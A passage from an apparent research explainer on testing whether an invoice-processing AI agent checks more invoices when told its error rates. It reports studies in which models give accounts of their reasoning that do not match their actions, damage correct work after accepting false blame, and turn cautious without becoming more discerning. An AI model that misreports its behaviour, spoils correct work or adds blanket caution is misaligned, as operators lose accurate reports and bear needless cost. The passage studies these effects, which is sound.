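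If the operator puts the error rates in the agent's standing instructions, the agent will read them before it drafts anything, so each arm will need its own drafts and the test will be less sensitive. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would take about 1,100 routine invoices per arm. A quick first test with 100 invoices of each type would reveal only large changes, of about 20 percentage points, in how often the agent checks.

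The operator should repeat the test with the same error rates worded differently, because small changes in wording have had large effects on some models.

### No change and blanket caution

An agent that checks equally often in all four arms may be ignoring the figures, or it may already check nearly every foreign invoice without them and so have no reason to change. The operator can tell which from the no-figure arm. An unchanged response to the overall rate is also correct here. To test whether the agent uses the figures at all, the operator can try a few invoices with a stated error rate of 95%. An agent that still leaves them unchecked is almost certainly ignoring the number.

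An agent that responds with blanket caution checks more of both routine and foreign invoices, and the increase is about the same whether the rates it sees are correct or shuffled. The total cost may rise even though fewer mistakes get through. Some models in the contract experiment also became more cautious without becoming more discerning.

A change in the agent's behavior may come from the options in the prompt rather than the error rate. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models became much less accurate on true-or-false questions when researchers added "Unknown" as a third option. Adding an unrelated random word instead had a similar effect. Naming abstention as a possible reply had a large effect in Moon's experiments too. The no-figure arm therefore has to offer the agent exactly the same choices as the other arms.

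A model's beliefs about its own ability can also make it more cautious, at least if it acquires them in training. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained copies of three small models towards either a negative or a positive belief about their own competence. The negative copies were 7 to 16 percentage points more likely to answer "I don't know" and 9 to 14 points more likely to stop after hearing that they were wrong. An accurate error rate in a prompt would probably have a smaller effect, because a line in a prompt influences a model much less than training does.

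### Changed words without changed actions

After reading the report, an agent might say that its error rate on foreign invoices is 42% and describe them as risky, yet check no more of them than before. An operator who read only the agent's explanations would conclude that the report had worked.

Mao and colleagues found this kind of gap. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted false blame in 41% of runs in one agent program and 55% in another, but it damaged correct work in 48% of runs in both. The gap can also go the other way. Claude Opus 5 rarely accepted the blame, but in about 12% of runs it cited the evidence that its work was right and damaged the work anyway.

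A model's rating of its own ability is easy to change. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) found that encouraging messages consistently raised models' ratings of their own ability, while the effect of critical messages varied a lot with the wording. If the invoice agent rates itself lower after a bad report, the wording may be the cause, and the lower rating doesn't mean it will check more invoices.

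### Lower accuracy after hearing of weakness

A report could also make the agent's decisions worse. In a test, the agent would then change some correct drafts into wrong decisions or, if it reads the rates before drafting, make more mistakes in the drafts themselves.

This can happen when someone tells a model that a particular answer is wrong. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points at an early stage of its training and by about 9 points at a later one. For every ten foreign invoices, an invoice agent that reacted this way to the report's figure for them would change at least 1.3 of its 5.8 right decisions to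 wrong ones and correct only about 0.25 of its 4.2 wrong ones, so the report would add about one mistake.

Vasudev and colleagues give a general rule for when an intervention raises the success rate. If p is the share of tasks that the agent fails without the intervention, r the share of those failures that it rescues and d the share of successes that it spoils, the intervention helps when

p > d/(r + d).

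Suppose the report makes the invoice agent reconsider every decision, and this corrects half of its mistakes. With an overall error rate of 6%, the report does more harm than good if reconsidering also changes more than about 3% of the right decisions to wrong ones. For foreign invoices alone, the limit is 36%. The agent should therefore leave routine drafts alone, even if reconsidering them takes no extra time or money.

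In the paper's own experiments, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of the questions correctly without warnings and 35% to 37% with them, even though the model that triggered the warnings predicted failure very well (AUROC 0.94 across the agents tested). Replacing the standard warning with a more detailed explanation lowered MiniMax-M2.1's accuracy to 25%. On household tasks, which the agents usually failed, the interventions did little harm and sometimes helped slightly.

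The warning text may not have caused all of the harm. Another model, Qwen3-8B, answered 57% correctly with no intervention, 50% with the warning and 52% with a silent version of the same intervention.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot with 50 to 100 tasks. From their pilot, they correctly predicted that interventions would help on the household tasks. But the agent completed only about 11% of the 50 tasks without help, so each run had only five or six successes that an intervention could turn into failures. A pilot of the invoice report would instead have few mistakes to correct, only about six in 100 invoices.

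A record of past mistakes can lower a model's accuracy even if nobody comments on it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and very large models were affected too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Agents that reason may therefore avoid this effect, but the study tested only one family of reasoning models.

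None of these experiments told a model its true error rate and then measured the model's accuracy. Telling a model "You get 42% of foreign invoices wrong" may well do less harm than telling it "this answer is wrong", because the first statement is milder and also true. The invoice test would measure any harm by counting the spoiled drafts. If there were many, the operator could program the payment software to send every foreign invoice for a check, instead of letting the agent decide.
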